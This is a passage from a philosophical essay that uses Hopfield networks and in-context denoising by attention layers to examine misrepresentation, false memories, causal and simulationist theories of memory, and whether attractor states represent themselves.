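*In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* (Smart, Bietti and Sengupta, 2025) introduces such a task. In each problem, the model receives many clean samples from a new source and one more with random noise added, and it has to return the clean version of the noisy sample. The sources were random flat subspaces, random spheres, and sets of clusters. For the subspaces and spheres, the right answer is almost never one of the samples in the context, so exact recall would be a mistake.

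For noise with variance $\sigma^2$ and samples of equal length, Smart and colleagues proved that one softmax update with $\beta = 1/\sigma^2$ approaches the best possible estimate as the context grows. The best estimate, meaning the one with the smallest average squared error, is the average of the possible answers weighted by their probabilities. They then trained single attention layers from random starting weights on 16-dimensional vectors, with contexts of 500 samples. The layers came close to the smallest possible error on all three kinds of source, and their learned matrices were close to multiples of the identity, as the theory predicted.

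A trained layer of this kind takes a single downhill step on an energy whose stored patterns are the context samples. Taking more steps can make the estimate worse. In one example with 20 samples on a circle of radius 1 and a noise variance of 10, repeated updates led to the same minimum regardless of the query. If the samples were evenly spaced, each update near the centre would keep only a twentieth of the query's remaining influence.

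The three-person network shows the same effect. With the damaged cue at $\beta = 0.25$, we can calculate the expected squared distance from the true pattern for three possible answers:

- The average after one update has an expected error of 2.9.
- A itself, which would be exact recall, has 3.4.
- The settled equal average has 5.3.

Squared error favours averages, but some tasks need a single answer. Someone who has to telephone the person in the photograph needs one name, and choosing A is right 79 per cent of the time. Smart and colleagues also leave open whether networks with many layers would gain from several steps on harder problems.

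Even so, these results count against treating the settled state as the representation. In the circle example, only the state after one update varies with the clean sample, so on a covariation theory only that state has content about the sample. A function theory gives the same result, because training optimized the layer's output after one update, not the state it would reach after more updates.

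Krotov and colleagues point out that once an associative memory has settled, it can be read at any time, whereas a network with ten layers must be read after ten steps. This helps when the reader has no clock or the hardware's timing is imprecise. A transformer's next layer doesn't need this, since it always reads after one update. If engineers had trained the same attention layer to be read only after settling, training would presumably have adjusted $\beta$ and the keys to make the settled state accurate, and that state would then have the better claim to be what the layer represents.

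## False memories in people and the theories that classify them

Human memory errors are a good test of how something that nobody stored can misrepresent, because people report them in sentences we already know how to read. When someone says that the word "sleep" was on a list, we know what the claim is about and what would make it false. The final state of an eight-unit network, by contrast, has content only once we specify a rule for reading it.

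### A word that was never on the list

The psychologist James Deese found a reliable way to produce such errors in 1959, and Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott revived it in 1995. Participants study a list of words such as "bed", "rest" and "awake", all associated with a missing word, in this case "sleep", and then write down every word they remember. In Roediger and McDermott's first experiment, with lists of 12 words, participants recalled the missing word 40 per cent of the time. In their second, with a larger set of lists, participants recalled it 55 per cent of the time. In a later recognition test, they accepted the missing words about as often as words that had been on the lists.

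These errors meet all the conditions for misrepresentation. The claim that "sleep" was on the list has definite content, the instructions made the list the target before anyone tried to recall it, and the content doesn't fit the target. If the experimenter had asked for the theme of the list, "sleep" would have been a good answer, just as a prototype can accurately describe a category even when it misdescribes one stored example.

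Participants knew the word "sleep" long before the experiment, so if their memories work anything like a Hopfield network, "sleep" is a stored pattern and not a spurious state. Their mistake is remembering that it appeared on this list. This is closer to what happens when a damaged photograph of Boris leads the network to Anna's pattern, because in both cases a stored memory is retrieved when it shouldn't be.

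The same is true of a 1981 experiment that De Brigard describes in *Simulationism and Memory Traces*. William Brewer and James Treyens asked participants to wait in an academic office, then took them to another room and tested their memory of what the office had contained. Participants were more likely to "remember" an absent object if people would expect to find it in such an office. They already knew what offices usually contain. Finding a human counterpart of an unstored attractor requires material that participants have never seen.

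### Unseen patterns that felt familiar

In *Artificial neural networks whispering to the brain*, Musca, Rousset and Ans (2009) used meaningless patterns of white squares on a 13-by-13 black grid. They generated the patterns by a random walk and randomly divided them into source items, which they used to train a network, and control items, which they left out of training.

Musca and colleagues used a network with 16 hidden units and one unit for each of the 169 squares, not a Hopfield network. A training program adjusted the network's weights until it could reproduce every source item almost exactly. The researchers then fed it random patterns and passed each output back in five times, which was enough to bring the output close to an attractor. They generated more than four million patterns this way.

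Some of these patterns might have been rough copies of source items, so Musca and colleagues kept only patterns that were closer to at least one control item than to any source item. They also required the average of the chosen patterns to be closer to the control items than to the source items. About 7 per cent of the patterns qualified.

In the first experiment, 44 students watched 4,500 of the chosen patterns for 0.4 seconds each, about half an hour in all, while looking out for an occasional cross. They then studied 36 other items of the same general kind. In the final test they had to pick out those 36 from a mixture that included 70 new items, 35 source items and 35 control items. In the second experiment, 70 other students watched 3,000 patterns and then judged whether each source or control item appeared for a short or a long time. Every item appeared for 0.2 seconds, but people tend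 to perceive familiar things as lasting longer.

| Average number of items per participant | Source items | Control items |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly recognised within 0.8 seconds (of 35) | 4.93 | 3.87 |
| Wrongly recognised within 1 second (of 35) | 8.93 | 7.77 |
| Judged "long" within 0.8 seconds (of 53) | 14.97 | 13.84 |
| Judged "long" within 1 second (of 53) | 16.63 | 15.60 |

After the students saw the attractors, the unseen items on which the network had trained felt slightly more familiar to them than the controls. The effect was about one item per person. It was statistically significant for the faster answers and just short of significance when slower ones were included. Musca and colleagues suggest that slower answers depend less on familiarity and more on conscious strategy. But the difference stays at about one item in both experiments, so the slower answers seem mainly to have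 added noise. The way the items were divided is unlikely to explain the result, because the network's training items for half of the students were the controls for the other half.

The eight-unit network can show how a set of patterns might convey an item that none of them closely resembles. If a fresh network stores only M and the blends `++-+-+--` and `+-++--+-`, Anna's pattern, A, is a settled state, and it remains one if the network also stores the reversals of all three. The average of these six patterns is zero at every unit, so it is no closer to A than to any other pattern. Each of the six differs from A at either two or six units. We can choose control patterns that each differ from one of the six at only one unit, but these are not settled states. The six patterns carry information about A through which units tend to have the same value, and comparing A with each pattern or with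 their average doesn't reveal this.

The students may have picked up similar regularities. In a simulation, Musca and colleagues trained new networks on the same 3,000 patterns, and these networks also reproduced the source items better than the controls. With 250 hidden units, the average error was 0.086 for the source items and 0.200 for the controls. The experiments don't show that brains have spurious attractors, because the attractors belonged to an artificial network, the students saw them as pictures, and nobody measured whether the students' own memories settled into attractors.

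Musca and colleagues acknowledge that the learning might have taken place in early visual processing instead of long-term memory. They also consider whether people saw the patterns as more like the source items than the measured distances suggest, but think this unlikely because the lists were random. That argument is weaker than it seems because the attractors came from a network trained on the source items, so they could share visible features with those items that the distance measure missed.

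### The causal theory of memory

In Musca's experiments, each source item is causally connected to the student's feeling of familiarity, because the item shaped the network, the network produced the patterns, and the student saw the patterns. Yet nobody would say that the student remembers the item. A theory that explains memory by its causes therefore has to specify which causal chains count as remembering.

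The philosophers C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher proposed the standard theory of this kind in 1966. Langland-Hassan explains in *Propping up the Causal Theory* that they began with three conditions. To remember an event, a person must represent it fairly accurately, must have observed it, and must represent it now partly because of that observation.

These conditions are not enough, as an example from Martin and Deutscher shows. Kent has an accident and describes it to his friend Gray. A second accident destroys Kent's memory of the first, and Gray tells him what happened. Kent later forgets this conversation and believes he remembers the first accident. His account is accurate, he was there, and his experience caused the account through what he told Gray. But he has relearned the event instead of remembering it. Martin and Deutscher therefore required the experience to leave a state in the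 person that lasts until recall and helps produce it. Philosophers usually call this state a memory trace.

They also required the trace to share structure with the event. They meant this to exclude someone whom an event had left so suggestible that he believed whatever he later heard about it. His suggestibility is an effect of the event but not a record of it. Many later philosophers have dropped this requirement because they think the format of a trace is a question for science.

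On this theory, a person can remember something without feeling that they are remembering it. Martin and Deutscher describe a painter who thinks he has invented a scene but is painting one from his childhood, and they say he remembers it. A settled state can be a memory in the same sense, even though nothing about it marks it as one.

### Misremembering and confabulation

The word-list error and a wholly invented story both fail Martin and Deutscher's accuracy condition, but they seem to be different kinds of mistake. The philosopher Sarah Robins calls the word-list error misremembering, because it depends on having retained something about the list. Someone who had retained nothing would have no reason to come up with "sleep". She contrasts this with confabulation, in which the person retains nothing relevant and the result is wholly inaccurate. Patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory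 disorder caused by a lack of vitamin B1, sometimes confabulate, sincerely describing events that never happened.

In *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, Bernecker (2017) argues that a confabulation can be true. His example is Jane, whose depression makes her remember every friendly person as unfriendly. When she meets Jennifer, who really is unfriendly, her later memory is correct, and the meeting caused it. But she would have had the same memory if Jennifer had been friendly. For Bernecker, a person confabulates when what they seem to remember doesn't depend in the right way on what they experienced. In genuine memory, a different experience would have led to a different memory that matched it.

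To apply these definitions to a network, suppose a robot has met Anna, Boris and Carla, and each unit in its network records one feature of a face. The robot treats whatever state the network reaches as its memory of the person in view. It now sees Anna, but its camera makes an error at unit 5. If unit 4 updates first, the network settles in M, the majority vote of the three patterns.

M has the right value for Anna at six of the eight units, and her pattern is still stored. By Robins's standard, this looks like misremembering. Bernecker's test gives a less uniform answer:

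| Units | How Boris and Carla vote | M as a description of Anna | Would M follow a change in Anna's pattern? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 6 and 7 | Against each other | Right | Yes, since she has the casting vote |
| 1 and 8 | Together, with Anna | Right | No |
| 4 and 5 | Together, against Anna | Wrong | No |

At units 1 and 8, M is right about Anna by luck, just as Jane is right about Jennifer. M would have had those values whatever Anna looked like. So half of M's values depend on Anna, a quarter are right by luck, and a quarter are wrong.

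The robot would still have reached M if it had met Dora instead of Anna, given the same image and the same order of updates. Dora's pattern, `+++----+`, differs from Anna's only at units 4 and 8, where Boris's and Carla's patterns agree and so determine M's sign whichever woman the robot met. Bernecker says that a memory should vary with the original experience across a wide range of possible changes, but he doesn't say how wide. He would not count M as a genuine memory in any case, because it is wrong at two units. Whether it is a confabulation depends on how closely a state must depend on the original experience to avoid being one.

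A spin-glass state is easier to classify. In the network with 1,000 units and 100 patterns, its overlap with Anna's pattern is only about 0.11 in either direction. Changing a detail of her pattern might change the state, but there is no reason to expect the new state to match the new detail. If the robot took this state as a memory of Anna, it would be confabulating by both Bernecker's and Robins's definitions.

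In a Hopfield network, however, the difference between misremembering and confabulation is a matter of degree. Anna's pattern is one of the 100 that shaped the weights, and every update uses the weights, so in that sense even the spin-glass state uses a retained trace of Anna. But a pattern's contribution to each unit's input is proportional to its overlap with the current state, so Anna's pattern contributes half as much in M as in a correct recall, and about a ninth as much in the spin-glass state.

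### Remembering without a trace requirement

Some philosophers think the causal theory demands too much. Simulationism, whose best-known defender is Kourken Michaelian, treats remembering as a way of imagining one's past. In the version De Brigard quotes, a person remembers an event if they now represent it and a reliable, properly functioning system for constructing episodes produced that representation while aiming to represent an event from their past. A person can therefore remember an event without retaining a trace of it.

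Two kinds of evidence led to this view. First, people's false memories are usually plausible, as in the office experiment, which suggests that people fill gaps in their memories with general knowledge. Second, remembering the past and imagining the future use many of the same brain regions, and some patients with amnesia have trouble with both.

Michaelian also uses reliability to classify errors. According to Bernecker, Michaelian treats misremembering as an inaccurate result of a reliable process, and confabulation as the result of an unreliable one. Bernecker replies that this doesn't explain why reliable recall regularly matches past events. He argues that there must be a reason, and that the obvious one is a causal connection with those events.

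De Brigard raises a different problem, familiar from theories of knowledge. Any particular act of recall belongs to many types of process, some more reliable than others. For example, when the eight-unit network updates its units in order from 8 to 1, it corrects a single error in A at units 5 to 8 but never one at units 1 to 4. A run that starts with an error at unit 4 and ends in M therefore belongs both to the process of correcting single errors in A, which works half the time, and to the process of correcting single errors at units 1 to 4, which always fails.

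De Brigard's solution, taken from Jack Lyons, is to describe the process as an algorithm and specify the range of conditions in which it works. For a Hopfield network, these conditions would include the number of patterns per unit, the noise level and the quality of the cue. A large, lightly loaded network given good cues is reliable, so its occasional blends would count as misremembering. An overloaded network is unreliable, so its spin-glass states would count as confabulations. These verdicts agree with those based on Robins's distinction, but they depend on how the network usually performs, whereas Robins's depend on what it retained in the particular run.

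De Brigard also describes remembering as a kind of inference, in which the brain uses incomplete information to work out which past experience most probably caused it. The same computation produces true and false memories, so a false memory doesn't show that anything has malfunctioned. This fits the run in which a damaged photograph of Boris leads to Anna's pattern, because Anna was the better guess from that cue. But it doesn't justify M, because the camera image in the robot's case differed from Anna's pattern at one unit and M differs from it at two, so recall made the robot's description of her worse.

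De Brigard, an early defender of simulationism, has changed his mind about memory traces and now argues that the theory can't explain remembering without them. Bensusan (2025) reports one of De Brigard's arguments in *When remembering gets it wrong*. If two people witness the same event but only one remembers it later, it is reasonable to think that something stayed in that person and not in the other.

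### Whether superposed weights keep memories apart

Bernecker and Michaelian both defended causal theories of memory with distributed traces, where many memories share the same set of connections, as they do in a Hopfield network. Robins objected that distributed traces are incompatible with the causal theory, because the theory distinguishes remembering from relearning by requiring a separate path from each event to the memory of it. In a distributed store, similar memories blend, and no trace retains a separate history.

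We can check this directly in a Hopfield network, using a simple version of Kent's case. Suppose a programmer subtracts Anna's contribution from the weights, so that A is no longer a settled state, and later restores that contribution from a backup. The weights return to exactly their earlier values, so we cannot tell from them whether the network kept Anna's pattern all along or lost it and relearned it.

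This does not yet refute the causal theory. The theory requires a connection to exist, but the connection need not be detectable from the weights. In a network that never lost Anna's pattern, we can say exactly what the original storage contributed, and that without it A would not be settled, so the connection exists.

Similar memories are a harder case. Suppose the faulty camera takes five photographs of Anna, each with an error at a different unit, and the network stores them all. Her clean pattern A is then a settled state, and it remains one if we remove any one of the photographs. A depends on the photographs as a group but not on any particular one, so recalling A can't count as remembering the day the camera took the second photograph.

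Langland-Hassan accepts that traces can be like this, and argues that everyday memory supports the idea. He has cooked saag paneer once, six months ago, and remembers it well. He first made oatmeal three months ago and has made it about once a week since. He can't remember that first time, although he can picture it accurately. If the brain kept a separate recording of each occasion, it would be unclear why later breakfasts should erase the first, and there would be little point in keeping a dozen recordings that he couldn't tell apart. He compares traces to stage props, which a theatre can reuse in many scenes.

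He then saves the causal theory by giving another mental state the job of linking a memory to its event. He describes two ways in which this could work:

- Cooking saag paneer caused him to believe that he had done so only once. That belief has lasted ever since, and together with his general-purpose props it produces the memory. Repeating an event destroys the belief, which explains why the first bowl of oatmeal is lost.
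- Jonah locks his door, walks to the lift and wonders whether he locked it. Having just seen himself do it, he can picture it unusually easily for a short time. He unconsciously takes this ease as a sign of recent experience, and so remembers locking the door.

Both exclude relearning, because the belief or the ease must last from the event until recall. A robot could use the first method by keeping a note, outside its network, that it had met Anna only once. To use the second, it would need a signal that fades. Hopfield's count of how many units change early in a run distinguishes familiar patterns from unfamiliar ones, but the count would be the same a year later if the weights stayed fixed.

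Bernecker could object that this lets a memory depend on whether an event happened without depending on how it went, when he requires both. If Langland-Hassan had never cooked saag paneer, he would not seem to remember cooking it. But suppose his props come from watching his wife cook the dish without burning the onions. He would then picture unburnt onions whether or not he burnt his own that evening.

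Langland-Hassan says the relevant kinds of event are very specific, so he could answer that the belief is about cooking saag paneer with burnt onions. But the belief would then store the details of one particular event and start to look like the separate trace it was meant to replace. His account works better for gist than for detail, and the same may be true of human memory.

### Traces without content

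Another response is to deny that traces represent anything. Langland-Hassan lists such proposals by Daniel Hutto and Anco Peeters, by Denis Perrin and by Markus Werning. On their views, a trace causally connects an experience with its recall but has no content of its own. De Brigard has similarly argued that a trace need not preserve the content of the experience.

Hopfield's weights fit this description quite well, since they contain no separate copy of Anna's pattern. They cause the network to reach A, and a reader then gives A its content. If human traces are similar, the brain stores no descriptions, so misremembering can't consist in corrupting a true one. The word-list experiment would leave behind a set of changed connections that make "sleep" easy to produce.

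Still, the weights carry information about the stored patterns, whereas a knock on the head can be a mere cause. Anyone who knows the update rule can calculate from the weights that A is a settled state. Whether this information counts as content depends on the theory. Shea, for example, would ask whether anything in the system exploits it, and the update process arguably does.

Bensusan goes further and holds that traces are unnecessary and that what a person has retained gets its content only at retrieval. Every act of recall combines stored material with later additions, such as new information and the circumstances of the moment. Misremembering works the same way, so Bensusan counts it as genuine memory. Bensusan also thinks De Brigard's minimal trace is too vague to be useful, since it could be anything that lasts. The two witnesses might differ because they learned different things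 afterwards or because they draw on different stored material.

This is partly right, because the same damaged cue can lead to either A or the blend X, so the result depends on more than what the network stored. But before any run, the weights already determine which states are settled. A feature rule can also be in place by then, in which case X has its content even if the network never reaches it.

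Bensusan also has to explain what makes a memory wrong, which is harder. In Bensusan's example, someone remembers eating corn tortillas in Granada ten years ago. A friend replies that corn tortillas were hard to find there at the time, and points to a picture of the restaurant's menu. Bensusan holds that the friend has assembled another memory from more material, and that later additions could correct that one too. This explains well how people discover their mistakes, but more material doesn't always give a better answer, since ten friends can share a false memory. The menu is good evidence because it probably matches what the kitchen served that evening, which doesn't depend on what anyone retrieves later.

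## Whether a settled state represents itself

When the eight-unit network has settled in A, `++++----`, every further update produces A again. Write $R(x)$ for the result of updating each unit of a state $x$ in turn. A settled state $x^*$ then satisfies

$$R(x^*) = x^*.$$

The settled state is on both sides of the equation, and at each moment it causes an exact copy of itself at the next. This may not be enough to conclude that the state represents itself.

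That conclusion needs a further step, because many things reproduce themselves in this sense without being about anything. If someone types a number into a calculator set to radians and keeps pressing the cosine key, the display settles at about 0.739, the number that equals its own cosine. Nobody thinks that this number is about itself. Calling the procedure "self-referential" could only mean that each output becomes the next input.

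### Why the claim matters for theories of consciousness

Several theories explain consciousness in terms of representation. In a higher-order theory such as David Rosenthal's, seeing a green ball is conscious when a second state represents the person as seeing it. The second state might misrepresent the perception as one of a red ball, or represent a perception that never took place, and it is then unclear what the person experiences. The philosophers Uriah Kriegel and Kenneth Williford have defended versions of another theory, in which a conscious state represents itself as well as the ball. Because that state is itself the perception, it can't represent a perception that doesn't exist.

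This theory still has to explain how a physical state comes to represent itself. If satisfying the equation were enough, any attractor in the brain would represent itself. Even if a state does represent itself, that might not be enough to make it conscious. Millikan points out that the splash of a beaver's tail can represent the time it happens, and nobody thinks the splash is conscious.

### Attractors as conscious states

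The best-developed theory that connects experience with settled states makes no use of self-representation. O'Brien and Opie (1999), in *A connectionist theory of phenomenal experience*, identify each experience with a stable pattern of activity in one of the brain's many networks. They call this a vehicle theory because it explains experience by the nature of these patterns, which are the vehicles of content, rather than by what the brain does with them. The pattern's content determines what the experience is like, but that content need not include the pattern itself.

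O'Brien and Opie give several reasons for requiring stability. Before a network settles, its activity changes too fast to form a single physical object with a fixed interpretation. Neurons also fire during dreamless sleep, but at random rates, which would explain why that activity produces no experience. Finally, one network can settle only if the input it receives from another is steady. They add that a computer simulation contains only a numerical description of a stable pattern, so the eight-unit network would have no experiences if simulated on a laptop.

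Other researchers had proposed weaker requirements for consciousness. David Rumelhart and colleagues suggested in 1986 that the contents of consciousness are an average of activity over a few hundred milliseconds, which could include activity in a network that is still settling. Dan Lloyd, in *Consciousness* (1995), identified conscious states with patterns of activation and placed unconscious information in connection strengths.

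On O'Brien and Opie's theory, a brain network that settled into a blend of memories, or into a state matching no memory, would have an experience just as one that recalled Anna would. This is compatible with the theory, since illusions are experiences too. But it means that stability could at most explain why a state is an experience, not why it is accurate.

Schröder (1999), in *What has consciousness to do with explicit representations and stable activation vectors?*, objects that "stable" means little without a time scale. An artificial network can settle while its input stays constant, but the brain's input is never constant. A change in activity could therefore mean that the network had not settled, or that it had settled and then received new input. He also rejects defining a stable state as one with a coherent interpretation. A network that classifies fruit might pass through a pattern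 for something half strawberry and half apple before settling. That pattern has a coherent interpretation even though no such fruit exists, so having a coherent interpretation doesn't make a state stable.

M, the majority vote of Anna's, Boris's and Carla's patterns, is stable even though it is only half like each of them, so a state's stability doesn't show that it matches something real.

In *What's new here?*, Mangan objects that O'Brien and Opie's theory doesn't allow any network to settle fully without producing an experience. Networks usually give the most information once they have settled, so the theory implies that unconscious processing never has this advantage, and O'Brien and Opie offer no evidence for that. Mangan doubts that full settling makes processing conscious, but he thinks it is worth asking whether something about the way a network settles could. Wolters and Phaf allow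 that stable states may be necessary for consciousness but deny that they are sufficient.

*Acausality and the Machian Mind* (Jameson, 2014) comes closer to the self-reading but is more speculative. Jameson, an engineer, suggests that each conscious moment is a stable fixed point in a network like Hopfield's, and that knowing something is "the sensing of a stable fixed point". When small disturbances push the network away from the point, it returns, and the contrast with nearby states brings out what the point means. Jameson also describes an identity relation between the self and its version a moment earlier, which he calls the simplest and strongest relation possible. This relation too has meaning only by contrast with alternatives.

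Unlike the bare equation, this includes a response to disturbance, which we can test on the eight-unit network. We flip one randomly chosen unit of a settled state, then update randomly chosen units until the network settles again. The network returns to A in half of the trials that start from A, and to M in 13 out of 28 (about 46 per cent) of those that start from M. Whatever did the sensing would need hundreds of trials to tell A from M. It could never tell A from A's reversal, because both respond to disturbance in exactly the same way. In a large network with few memories, a single flip would hardly ever dislodge either A or M. Jameson remarks that the feeling of knowing is often wrong, and that a Hopfield network with too many patterns easily recalls spurious ones. Both remarks would have the same explanation if knowing felt like settling.

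Jameson also mentions a difficulty for views that locate consciousness in attractors. Integrated information, which Giulio Tononi proposed as a measure of consciousness, is lowest at the attractors of a Hopfield network. A state that Jameson's theory counts as a conscious moment would therefore be among the least conscious on Tononi's. Jameson replies that the two theories may describe different networks, or the same network at different times.

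Kim (2025) makes the most direct link between fixed points and self-awareness in a conference poster abstract, *A Recursive Stability Model of Qualia*. He treats qualia, the felt qualities of experience, as fixed points of circuits that repeatedly refer to their own outputs. He claims that the mathematics captures "the necessary equivalence between existence and self-awareness", and suggests looking for such circuits in parts of the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex. He also describes Hopfield-like structures in the attention mechanisms of language models as "explicitly self-referential".

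The abstract contains no formulas or data, so its claims are hard to assess. The example of attention gives them little support, because a transformer doesn't repeat an attention layer until the output settles. A circuit that does feed its output back isn't necessarily aware of itself either, since repeatedly pressing a calculator's cosine key also feeds each output back in. Kim's equivalence would hold if every fixed point were aware of itself, but the argument has to establish that.

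### The test from spurious states

All fourteen settled states of the eight-unit network reproduce themselves perfectly, whether they are stored patterns, reversals or blends. If a user reads each unit as a feature of a face, A describes Anna correctly, while the blend X incorrectly includes a beard. A and X reproduce themselves equally well, so self-reproduction can't explain why only A describes her correctly. The same is true in a large network where a state matches no memory.

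A defender could answer that self-representation was only supposed to explain accuracy about the state itself, not accuracy about Anna. But if a state has itself as its content because it reproduces itself, the content and the target are the same thing, so they match whenever the state has a content at all. A state that fails to reproduce itself has no such content on this rule, so it doesn't misrepresent itself either.

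The rule also gives implausible results for states that are still changing. If A represents A because it produces A, then a state that produces something else should represent that other thing. The damaged cue `++++---+` would represent A in the runs where it leads to A, and X in the runs where it leads to X. Since it would represent whatever state it led to, it could never misrepresent anything either.

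When every weight is zero, all 256 states reproduce themselves. If reproducing itself were enough for a state to represent itself, erasing everything the network had learned would therefore maximize the network's self-representation.

The claim is riskier if we read the settled state as a forecast that it will still be there after the next update, because in a noisy network that forecast can be false. At a noise level of 0.25, a unit with an input of size $h$ takes the value opposite in sign to its input with probability $1/(1+e^{8h})$. Every unit of A has an input of size 5/8, so updating a randomly chosen unit changes A about 0.7 per cent of the time. Six of M's units have an input of size only 1/8, so the same kind of update changes M about 20 per cent of the time.

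The forecast is therefore more reliable for A than for M, and it gives us a claim about the state itself that can be false. However, the forecast would be just as reliable for A's reversal, which nobody stored. Stability makes the forecast correct more often, but the state serves as a forecast only if a reader treats it as evidence about the next state.

### Whether immunity to error is an advantage

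Some philosophers would welcome the idea that the self-reading can't be false. The thought "I am thinking now" is true whenever someone thinks it, and we still take it to have content. A self-representing state might be immune to error in the same way. Others say that we are acquainted with our experiences, meaning that we are aware of them directly, without a representation that could be wrong.

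This reply is right that a rule for content doesn't have to allow every representation to be false, and that a state that refers to itself has a guaranteed target. But the state can still describe itself wrongly. "This sentence has five words" and "This sentence has six words" both refer to themselves, and only the first is true. A state that represents itself as a perception of green, or as a genuine memory, can be wrong in the same way.

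A state can therefore be completely immune to error only if it has almost no content. It could mean "this", but not "this is a memory of Anna" or even "this is a memory". Such minimal content explains nothing that the network or its user does. X's false description of Anna explains why a user looks for a bearded woman, but adding that X also represents X explains nothing further.

In the thought "I am thinking now", the words "I" and "now" have a general use. They pick out different people and times on other occasions, and the thinker can combine them with other words to say something false, such as "I am asleep now". Because of this wider use, we can say what the thought means and then work out that it is true whenever someone thinks it. The self-reading of A has no comparable use, so it is immune to error only because its content is defined as whatever state is there.

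Acquaintance avoids some of these difficulties because it isn't supposed to be a kind of representation, but then the equation no longer supports it. Someone who believes that conscious states are acquainted with themselves, because experience seems that way, can believe it whether or not those states are attractors. If they say instead that settling creates the acquaintance, they have to accept that the calculator has it too or explain what the calculator is missing. In the second case, settling alone would not explain the acquaintance, because it would also depend on the missing feature.

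### A unit that means "this state was stored"

A state could take a real risk about itself if part of it described what kind of state it was. Here is an invented example, with no published model behind it. Add a ninth unit to the network and set it to + in every stored pattern, meaning it to stand for "this state was stored":

```
unit   1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9
A      +  +  +  +  -  -  -  -  +
B      +  +  -  -  +  +  -  -  +
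C      +  -  +  -  +  -  +  -  +
```

The Hebbian rule sets the weights as before. All three patterns are still settled, though they now overlap slightly because they share the ninth unit.

To find the input to unit 9, we multiply each of the first eight units of the current state by the corresponding value in each stored pattern, add the products, and divide by nine. For M, each of the three patterns contributes 4, so the input is 12/9 and unit 9 settles at +. The other units of M have inputs of size 12/9 or 2/9, all supporting their present values, so the whole state `+++-+---+` is settled. This state was never stored, and if the ninth unit means what its designer intended, the state describes itself falsely.

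For the reversal of A, the contributions are −8, 0 and 0. Unit 9 settles at −, which is correct if − means "not stored". For X they are 4, −4 and −4, so unit 9 is again at − and again correct. The nine-unit network has fourteen settled states in all:

| Settled states | Number | Unit 9 | Is unit 9 right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 3 | + | Yes |
| M and the blends with one pattern reversed | 4 | + | No |
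| Blends with two or three patterns reversed | 4 | − | Yes |
| Reversals of A, B and C | 3 | − | Yes |

The unit correctly marks ten of the fourteen states. A − is always correct, but four of the seven states marked + were not stored.

Larger networks have the same problem. The reversal of any settled state is also settled, so a unit like this is at + in half of a network's settled states, whatever the network has learned. If fewer than half of the settled states are stored patterns, the unit's value must be wrong in some of them. Among spin-glass states, its value is right no more often than chance.

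The counts don't show how often a user would meet each mistake. Suppose the cue is a copy of A with one random error in the first eight units, and the user starts unit 9 at +. The extra unit helps recall. The network now returns to A in seven runs out of eight, compared with half of all runs without it. In every other run it settles in M, with unit 9 at +. The user therefore sees a + every time, including every time that recall fails, and learns nothing from it. (Starting the unit at + also assumes the answer. If it starts at − and unit 8 is the damaged one, the network settles in X in a third of runs, and unit 9 correctly stays at −.)

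Storing M with unit 9 at −, as an example of a blend, doesn't solve the problem. If the programmer stores this pattern once, the original three outweigh it, and unit 9 turns to + again when the network is in M. If the programmer stores it twice, unit 9 stays at −, but A, B and C are no longer settled. Storing M also makes the − value incorrect, because it means "not stored".

### What would make the unit about the whole state

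So far, the ninth unit's meaning comes from the designer's intention, not from anything in the network. Unit 1 is also + in all three patterns, has the same weights to units 2 to 8 as unit 9 does, and agrees with unit 9 in every settled state. Yet someone who reads the units as features takes unit 1 to mean "wears glasses". Swapping the meanings of the two units would not change how the network behaves.

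For unit 9 to be about the other units, something has to use it differently from them. Suppose a robot acts on the face described by units 1 to 8 when unit 9 is at +, but takes another photograph when it is at −. The robot kept this habit because it made the robot less likely to greet the wrong person. A consumer now treats unit 9 as a comment on the other units, and the comment helps explain the robot's success. Shea's test gives the same answer, since the robot would do better if the unit's value corresponded more closely to whether the pattern was stored. When the robot trusts M, unit 9's content doesn't fit its target, and this false content explains why the robot didn't take another photograph.

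It is less clear that the state represents itself. Unit 9 could mean "this nine-unit state was stored", which is partly about unit 9 itself, or only "the other eight units hold a stored pattern". One reading can be true and the other false only if the first eight units are in A, B or C while unit 9 is at −, because then the eight-unit pattern was stored but the nine-unit state was not. No such state is settled, because unit 9 turns to +. A robot that reads only settled states would therefore do equally well on either reading, and nothing in its history could favour the one on which the state is about itself. It is simpler to say that one part of the network monitors another.

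Axel Cleeremans and colleagues built metacognitive networks that make this division explicit. One network performs a task, and a second learns to judge from the first one's activity whether the answer is right. The second network can learn from both right and wrong answers, whereas Hebbian training gave unit 9 only examples with a +. The second network's judgment does not make the first network's answer represent itself.

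A defender of self-representation can reply that the boundary depends only on how we choose to group the units. A book's table of contents describes the rest of the book, and we can naturally say that the book describes itself. Similarly, if we count all nine units as one state, that state represents itself by having a part that represents the rest. Some philosophers who hold that conscious states represent themselves accept this kind of structure.

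The reply is fair, but it gives up the advantage over higher-order theories. Once one part of a state describes another, the description can be wrong, as it is in M. If the ninth unit's description determined what the experience was like, M would seem to be a genuine memory, but if the other eight units determined it, the ninth would make no difference to the experience. Higher-order theories face the same problem when a perception and the state that represents it disagree, except that here the disagreement is between parts of a single state.

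It also means that a better monitor needs information from outside the part that describes the state. In each stored pattern of the nine-unit network, the least supported unit has half as much support as the most supported one, while in the blends the ratio is 1/6 or zero. A circuit that read this energy profile would reject all eight blends but accept the three reversals, which unit 9 would reject. Together, the profile and unit 9 distinguish A, B and C from the other eleven settled states, but only for a reader that compares the two.
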